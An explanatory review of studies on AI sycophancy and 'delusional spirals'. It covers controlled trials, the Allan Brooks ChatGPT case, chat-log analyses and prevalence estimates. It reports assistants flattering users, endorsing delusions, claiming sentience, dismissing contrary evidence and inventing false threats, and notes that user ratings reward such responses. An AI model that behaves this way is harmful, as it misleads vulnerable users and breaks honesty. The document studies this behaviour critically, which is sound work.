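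People who used the agreeing assistant felt increasingly understood by it. They became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social contact, by 0.20 standard deviations. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, about 58% of the comparison group would be more satisfied than the average user of the agreeing assistant.

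Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks and did not differ from certainty in the neutral group. The researchers also detected no change in how highly people rated themselves or in intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one might be wrong. In the same team's single-conversation experiment, people had rated the agreeing chatbot higher than the neutral one for giving them confidence and clarity. If that advantage had grown with repeated use, it should have been obvious after 12 conversations.

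### Reliance and belief

These results fit a loop of reliance better than a loop of belief. In a loop of reliance, the assistant makes the user feel understood, the user brings it more problems, and conversations with friends and relatives become less satisfying by comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues found that all of these feelings and preferences changed in the expected direction. A loop of belief would have to start with a rise in certainty, which they did not find.

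The study doesn't show a loop of reliance in which people who feel understood use the assistant more, because the researchers scheduled the sessions and paid people to attend. Participants could still leave, and about 16% of those assigned to an assistant did not complete all 12 sessions. This rate did not differ significantly among the three assistants, so there is no clear sign that the agreeing one kept more people. A bonus for completing every session may have hidden a difference.

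Reliance could still affect users' beliefs indirectly if they hear fewer objections from other people, but three weeks may be too short for that to change how certain users are.

### What the study of advice could not test

Participants could choose a new topic for every session, so someone's first certainty rating might be about a friendship and their last about a sleep problem. The ratings therefore show whether agreement makes people more certain in general, but not whether they become more certain of a particular belief, such as "my sister has always resented me", over several conversations about it.

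Clearing the history also removed one way a loop could work. An assistant with memory might begin the sixth conversation with a note that the user's sister is hostile, and build on it. Even a short profile of the user made models more agreeable in tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. The assistant in this study could respond only to what the user wrote that day. But users could remember earlier conversations, so anyone who had become surer could still have returned with a firmer message and received more agreement.

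Kirk and colleagues tested memory by letting the model see some participants' earlier conversations. This made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. Memory may therefore add little to enjoyment, but these ratings don't measure its effect on beliefs. Memory could also affect behavior, because people act on what assistants tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026), which studies personalized models over time, cites research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

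### Four weekly arguments on one subject

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes data from 770 Italian adults who each discussed one subject, either climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation, once a week for four weeks. Each person talked with the same model throughout, either GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 or a Mistral model. After each ten-turn conversation, participants rated how convinced they were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion.

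Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, found that participants' conviction remained fairly stable. Those who began highly convinced rarely became much less so. Participants' reports of having changed their opinion varied more, and those who trusted AI more reported more change. The researchers suggest that people can feel influenced by an assistant's arguments while keeping their original position.

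These results show little about agreement, because the models had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in participants' arguments. On-screen prompts also encouraged participants to challenge the models. The study had no comparison group with an agreeing assistant or with no assistant. Participants did not rate their conviction before the first conversation, so the study would have missed a large effect from it.

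People stayed convinced through four rounds of criticism, but this doesn't show that their beliefs had become entrenched, because the beliefs may have been just as hard to change in the first week.

The main analysis could also have hidden a slow drift in conviction. The researchers sorted ratings into five bands and counted how often people moved between them. One band covers ratings from 60 to 90, so someone whose conviction rose by 5 points a week, from 65 to 80, would have stayed in the same band. The researchers showed that people stayed in their bands more often than they would have if the ratings had been shuffled. This means that people who were confident one week tended to be confident the next, which could be true even if everyone was slowly becoming more confident.

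Dropout is another concern. Of 2,644 people who registered, only 814 finished all four conversations, and 770 passed the quality checks. People who disliked having a chatbot criticize their views may have been more likely to leave.

### A month of daily conversations

Studies with more frequent conversations have mostly measured people's feelings about the assistant. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with OpenAI in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human.

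| Assigned topics | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The random assignment makes it likely that the topics caused the difference in people's preference for AI. Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern in reliance, which included wanting to discuss problems with the model between sessions and acting on its advice. Participants with emotional topics relied on the model more than those with political topics, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Reliance therefore changed at different rates in the two groups, as a loop of reliance predicts, but the difference came from the conversation topics, not from sycophancy.

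Shi and colleagues also found that people whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to choose AI afterward. An increase of one standard deviation in validation was associated with nearly double the odds, the difference between a 32% chance and a 48% chance. But the researchers did not vary the amount of validation, so people who were already warming to ChatGPT may have confided in it more and received more validation as a result. How often people shared their problems predicted their later preference almost as well as validation did.

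Even one conversation can change whom people want to talk to. In two other experiments by Shi and colleagues, participants discussed an emotional experience for five minutes with an AI or a human stranger. Afterward, 70.1% of those who talked with the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked with a person. The effect also appeared among people who had originally asked for a human.

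Interest in a chatbot can fade or grow with repeated use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier research in which 118 people had seven short conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks. They became less attracted to it and told it less about themselves. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's sense that the model understood them fell by 1.7 points per week, and faster with relationship-seeking models. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, that sense rose with an assistant that agreed with users. Agreement may make people feel understood for longer than friendliness does, but the two studies also used different models and topics.

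Few of these trials measured beliefs about anything except the assistant. Kirk and colleagues report that four weeks of use shifted people's beliefs about AI consciousness. The relationship-seeking models in their study expressed emotions and claimed to have lived experiences, so the shift may have come from what the models said about themselves rather than from agreement with what users already thought.

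Changes in belief can build up across conversations only if they last from one conversation to the next. In experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for an assigned political position. The study confirmed that such conversations can have lasting effects on attitudes. Hearing one's own opinion repeated may have a weaker or shorter effect than hearing new arguments for someone else's.

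### Whether people return for agreement

A feedback loop across sessions also requires people to come back. Experimental results seem to conflict on whether sycophancy makes people more likely to return.

| Experiment | Subject | Agreeing assistant compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal situations | Neutral and challenging assistants | 54.6% of 500 people chose the agreeing one, against 33.3% expected by chance |
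| Cheng and colleagues | Conflicts with other people | A disapproving assistant | People were 13% more likely to say they would return |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Decisions, often for money | An ordinary assistant | People were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again |

Much of the difference may come from which assistants were compared. Suppose people like an assistant best when 65% of its arguments support them, and less the further it is from that point. A neutral assistant, at 50%, is 15 points away. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary assistant, at 62%, is 3 points away, and their more sycophantic one, at 77%, is 12 points away. People would then like the ordinary assistant best, the more sycophantic one second and the neutral one least. The 65% is invented, but Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may be close to the level of validation that users like best.

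Kirk and colleagues found that people liked moderately relationship-seeking models more than either cold or very relationship-seeking ones. On a scale where 0 was the unmodified Llama model and 1 was the most relationship-seeking version, the median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28.

The subjects also differed. People describing a personal situation may have wanted sympathy more than people making decisions for money did. Those who picked the agreeing assistant in Ibrahim and colleagues' study were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

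The 54.6% may overstate how many people would prefer agreement after weeks of use, because participants had exchanged only three turns with each assistant. Over 20 sessions in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, relationship-seeking models lost more than half of their early advantage in engagement. If the appeal of agreement fades in the same way, users' first impressions will be a poor predictor of whether they return.

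None of these experiments measured whether people returned to an assistant in their own time. Conlon and Schwardmann came closest, since in a later task they gave some participants the chatbot they had asked for. The others recorded stated preferences. A feedback loop in beliefs also requires people to return to the same subject. Someone who likes an agreeing assistant might use it every day for recipes, travel plans and work emails without mentioning the suspicion it once confirmed.

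### How much build-up the studies could have missed

Ibrahim and colleagues had about 340 people in each group. In a simple comparison of two groups that size, the margin of error is about 0.15 standard deviations, or about 0.11 if people's starting scores predict their final scores well. The null results for humility and self-rating therefore don't rule out an effect of 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations after three weeks, or about 0.01 per session. If each three weeks of use added 0.15 and none of it faded, the total effect would reach 2.6 standard deviations in a year. If half of the total faded every three weeks, the effect would never exceed 0.3.

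Averaging over a whole study is an especially poor way to detect effects that build up over time. Kirk and colleagues found that people rated relationship-seeking models 0.22 points more helpful than colder ones on average, with a margin of error that allowed a difference of up to 2.3 points. If the gap started at zero and widened steadily, its final size would be twice its average, so an average of 2.3 would mean a final gap of 4.6. The researchers also tested whether the gap changed over time and found no significant change.

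Conlon and Schwardmann's data allow a similar check within a single hour. The convergence with the ordinary assistant was about 0.06 standard deviations stronger in the last five tasks than in the first five. The reported p-value of 0.36 implies a margin of error of about 0.12 on that difference, so the true convergence could have weakened by up to about 0.06.

A small average effect could also come from a few people who are strongly affected. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the agreeing assistant did not have larger effects on people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. But their main outcomes concerned relationships, humility and self-image. In the Talk2AI study, trust in AI did predict how much people said their opinions had changed, so the people most at risk of relying on an assistant may not be those whose beliefs it affects most.

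Following people for longer is a more efficient way to detect a slow build-up of certainty than recruiting more of them. Suppose agreement adds 0.05 standard deviations to certainty every three weeks and nothing fades. A three-week study would need about 6,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. After 12 weeks the effect would be 0.2 standard deviations, and about 390 people per group would be enough. Participants would also have to return to the same belief throughout the study. Ibrahim and colleagues tested an agreeing assistant on changing topics, while Talk2AI tested critical assistants on a fixed topic.

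## Chat logs and reported cases

In the experiments, people talked with an assistant for a few minutes at a time, on a schedule set by researchers. Some users talk with one for hours a day about a single idea, and a few have come to believe that they had discovered new physics or that their chatbot was conscious. In their chat logs, assistants repeatedly endorse such beliefs and often add to them. But most of these logs come from people who report harm, so they can't show how often this happens or whether the agreement caused the beliefs.

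### Three weeks with ChatGPT

The case of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto, is one of the best documented. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) dates its start to May 6, 2025. OpenAI had withdrawn its unusually flattering GPT-4o update a week earlier, so that update doesn't explain what followed.

Brooks had an idea about numbers and time that he called "temporal math". Futurism reports that the name was already taken, so he asked ChatGPT to help him find another, and they settled on "chronoarithmics". Although Brooks had asked for a name, ChatGPT began treating the idea as a new field and asked whether he was ready to set out the theory's core principles. Over the next few days it kept telling him the work was groundbreaking.

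Brooks had doubts and asked ChatGPT more than 50 times for an honest opinion. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it answered, "Not even remotely crazy."

As the claims grew, Brooks came to believe that his formula could take down the internet and power a levitation beam, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. By then ChatGPT was doing more than praising his mathematics. Fortune (2025) reports that it led him to believe that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger.

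Brooks began to doubt the discovery when nobody he contacted about it replied, according to the public radio station WAER (2026). He then took ChatGPT's claims to Google's Gemini, which eventually responded that they were impossible. When he confronted ChatGPT, it responded that none of it was real. He had spent 300 hours in the conversation over 21 days.

Brooks's belief was extreme, and for a time he was very sure of it, but it wasn't especially entrenched. He gave it up within weeks once he met evidence from outside the conversation. Brooks has since sued OpenAI and taken a job with a support group for people with similar experiences, so he has a stake in how others see the case. But the written record of the conversation, more than a million words long, doesn't depend on his memory.

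### What chatbots wrote to 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examined 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. The researchers found these people through a survey, journalists and a support group, and left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Where the model was known, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o.

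The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as expressing romantic interest. A Gemini model then scored how well each code fitted every message, given the three messages before it. To check the model, human raters judged 560 messages, 20 for each code. The table shows the average rate across the 19 users, so that one person who supplied 31% of the messages doesn't dominate the results.

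| What the message did | Share of messages | Labels that most human raters confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirmed or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User endorsed a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

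The figure for grand significance is probably much too high. If human raters confirmed only 4 in 13 of all such labels, the true rate would be about 12%, although 13 messages are too few for a reliable correction. The figures for affirmation and sentience are better supported.

Chatbots endorsed delusions about twice as often as users did. The chatbots may have gone further than the users, but the difference could also arise because users write shorter messages. If a user typed "go on" and received several paragraphs about a new theory of consciousness, only the reply would count as endorsing a delusion.

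These rates also lack a comparison group. GPT-4o may have affirmed 65% of what all its users wrote, including the great majority who never became deluded. To find out whether affirmation raises the risk, researchers would need the same measurements from similar people who used the chatbot just as much and came to no harm.

The study also provides little evidence about entrenchment. Psychiatrists define delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in the face of conflicting evidence, but the study's code for a delusion required only that the idea be highly implausible and that the writer seem to believe it. The model labeled 2.7% of chatbot messages as dismissing counter-evidence, but the human raters did not agree on any example among the 20 messages they checked. In at least one clear case, a user brought articles and other people's accounts that contradicted a belief about AI sentience,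 and the chatbot dismissed them.

### Endorsement and longer conversations

If agreement keeps people talking, conversations should continue for longer after agreeing messages. For each code, the researchers compared how many messages followed a message with the code and one without it, at the same relative position in a conversation. The rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Conversations also continued for longer after the chatbot overstated its abilities or ascribed grand significance to the user. The paper doesn't single out plain endorsement of a delusion as one of the strongest predictors of longer conversations.

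This method can't show that the messages prolonged the conversations. A message halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500 after it, while one halfway through a 20-message conversation has 10. Comparing messages at the same relative position therefore mostly shows which kinds are more common in long conversations. Someone who has fallen in love with a chatbot will probably talk to it longer and mention love more often. The researchers acknowledge that such messages could promote heavy use or result from it.

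### Who keeps a delusion going

Mehta and colleagues used the logs of the same 19 people to test whether the chatbots influenced users or merely echoed them. They compared two statistical models. In the first, a delusional message from either side could raise the odds of later delusional messages from both. The second left out the chatbot's influence on the user. The first model fitted the logs much better, so the chatbot's messages helped to predict what the user would write next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages.

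The two-way model also gives the average size of each influence.

| Influence | Odds of a delusional message multiplied by about |
|---|---|
| Chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones | 3.0 |
| User's earlier messages on their later ones | 1.5 |
| Chatbot's messages on the user's | 1.5 |
| User's messages on the chatbot's | 1.3 |

A delusional message from a user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with what it had already written lasted longer. These chatbots therefore tended to continue a delusion, whereas a chatbot that only mirrored the user would have dropped it as soon as the user did. A user who began to have doubts might still have received more endorsement, as Brooks did.

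Some of this consistency may come from the method. A long conversation about one delusion will contain many delusional messages from the chatbot, whether or not each one influences the next. The model that labeled each message also saw the three messages before it, which could have made neighboring labels more alike.

The better fit of the two-way model does not prove causation either. If a user is becoming manic, the chatbot's replies might turn delusional slightly before the user's messages do, and so predict those messages without affecting them. Mehta and colleagues say that only an experiment could determine causation, and that running one that might make people delusional would be unethical.

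### How often it happens in ordinary use

Estimating how often this happens requires conversations that weren't selected because someone reported harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study from Anthropic and academic researchers, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them (about 1 in 1,300), Claude responded in a way that had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, such as confirming a delusion or inventing information. In 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100), the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of that belief.

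In the conversations with moderate or severe potential, Claude validated what the user already believed much more often than it invented information, which it rarely did. In one group of conversations, users suspected that people were watching them, and Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Most users asked for validation and then built on it, and few tested the belief against reality.

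In most of these conversations, the user's picture of reality also became more distorted as the conversation went on. When users asked for moral verdicts or decisions about what to do, the pattern was usually stable. This is the best evidence from ordinary use that a feedback loop can form within a conversation, and it suggests the loop is more typical of suspicions and grand theories than of questions such as "Was I wrong?" But the researchers got these proportions by having a model interpret summaries of groups of conversations, not by measuring the user's belief at each turn.

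In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort reality received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Users gave lower ratings when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. A company that trained a model on such ratings would risk rewarding distortions that users hadn't noticed.

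Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a belief over several weeks. They consider their figures for actual harm a lower bound, because someone who acts on a false belief may never mention it to Claude. Classifier errors could make the figures too high or too low.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though the two groups may overlap. Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million, which would make 0.07% about 560,000 people.

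The 560,000 figure is not a count of people with psychosis or of people harmed by ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that a detector for something so rare will produce false positives. If it wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. Some people also develop psychosis or mania every week without a chatbot contributing to it.

A change in the assistant could provide better evidence. OpenAI reports that an October 2025 update raised GPT-5's compliance with the company's guidelines from 27% to 92% on a set of difficult mental health conversations. If agreement had been causing many delusions, fewer users should have shown signs of them afterward. But OpenAI also warns that its methods may change, so later figures might not be comparable.

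### Cases that reach a support group

The best-known count of cases comes from the Human Line Project, the support group that Brooks joined. According to Patriquin's *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*, Etienne Brisson founded it in March 2025, while a family member was in the hospital after a breakdown. The Logic reports that the group has helped 357 people and referred 12 of the 19 users in the chat-log study. Audience Intelligence's summary of a BBC investigation gives a later count of 414 cases.

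People reach the group by hearing about it and asking for help. WAER reports that one man, James, still believed he had to rescue his chatbot when he read about Brooks in *The New York Times* and recognized his own situation. The count therefore depends partly on press coverage. It leaves out anyone who never heard of the group or doesn't think anything is wrong, and it may include people who would have become ill anyway. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports that the group began screening new members to keep out trolls, not to establish what had caused each person's beliefs.

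Brooks told the Hustle that he sees three kinds of delusion in the group. Some members believe they have made discoveries in mathematics or logic, and some have spiritual beliefs, which are harder to disprove. In the third kind, the chatbot sides with the member in a conflict with other people, much as the agreeing chatbots did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

Clinical evidence is still limited. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites a published report on one patient with new psychosis, and a review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. Clinicians' notes are useful because they don't depend on a patient joining a support group. But all 38 were already psychiatric patients, so the review can't show how chatbots affect people with no mental illness.

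### Users who notice the flattery

Many users recognize sycophancy, and not all of them object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) covers 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments by 54,014 people on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT, from the second half of 2025. Some users tested ChatGPT by proposing a bad business idea or asking the same question with a different slant. Others gave the same request to a competing chatbot, which is also how Brooks finally got a different answer.

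The researchers estimated that 9.46% of the discussions expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and 9.96% positive ones. About 8% were about instructions for making ChatGPT less agreeable, and 1.29% mentioned a loss of trust. One user complained that ChatGPT answered every objection with "You're correct", which made its opinion worthless. Another had been sure that a project would succeed, but abandoned it after realizing that this confidence came from flattery.

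Users who welcomed ChatGPT's agreement often described trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. Some compared it to the unconditional acceptance that the psychotherapist Carl Rogers recommended, and some credited it with saving their lives. These users may know that ChatGPT would support almost anyone. In models where users discount expected flattery, the flattery is only bad evidence. For these users it is also a comfort, and they still feel comforted when they recognize it as flattery.

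The percentages are rough. Noshin and colleagues used 73 words related to sycophancy to search for posts and then counted the emotional words in them, which can easily lead to sarcasm being counted as praise. The figures also don't measure what share of ChatGPT's users notice sycophancy, because the search targeted posts about the subject, and people who trust every reply have little reason to write one.

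### Other explanations for the cases

The logs and cases show that a false belief can grow over weeks of conversation while an assistant keeps endorsing it, but they can't show what the same person would have believed after talking to a more critical assistant, or to none. Jared Moore, who led the chat-log study, was cautious about causation, telling Dupré (2026) in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" the spirals.

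Some of these people may have been ill already. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* notes that researchers don't yet know whether delusions involving AI are new or a new outlet for existing psychotic tendencies. People have long had delusions about the technology of their time, including radio and television. In the chat-log study, 15 of the 19 users stated at least five times that they had, or thought they had, a mental disorder. The raters confirmed only 6 of the 10 such labels they checked, and some users may have made these statements after the trouble began. But Brooks had no history of mental illness.

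Illness and an assistant's agreement could also contribute to psychosis together. Hudon and Stip (2025) use "AI psychosis" as a descriptive label, not a diagnosis, and discuss it in terms of the stress-vulnerability model, in which psychosis develops when stress acts on an existing vulnerability. An agreeing assistant might then strongly affect a few vulnerable people, and this would not be visible in the averages reported in most of the experiments.

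People who are already convinced may also go looking for agreement. Most users in the Claude conversations asked for validation, so some of the assistant's apparent influence may come from the user's persistence. Brooks repeatedly asked for honesty, which seems to count against this explanation in his case. But users who thought they were under surveillance also kept asking Claude whether they were crazy, and people sometimes ask that question hoping to hear "no".

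Long sessions might do harm whatever the assistant says. Brooks's 300 hours over 21 days come to about 14 hours a day, which leaves about ten for sleep, work and caring for three children. Lack of sleep can trigger mania and psychosis, and mania can in turn keep someone awake and using the assistant. A study that compared heavy users of agreeable assistants with light users of critical ones could not separate the effect of agreement from the effect of time spent.

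Finally, some assistants supplied the false belief. One user in the chat-log study came to believe there was a way to see into the future because the chatbot had explained some physics incorrectly. Another asked for mind-blowing insights and received a "Stillness Wave Theory", which the two then developed together. In the BBC investigation, according to Audience Intelligence, a man waited with a switchblade for a van full of killers because a Grok chatbot had told him they were coming. Mirroring can't explain these cases, because the users didn't already hold these beliefs. The chatbots may have been giving users the kind of answer they wanted, but an assistant that made the same claims to everyone, regardless of what they wanted, could also have misled these people.
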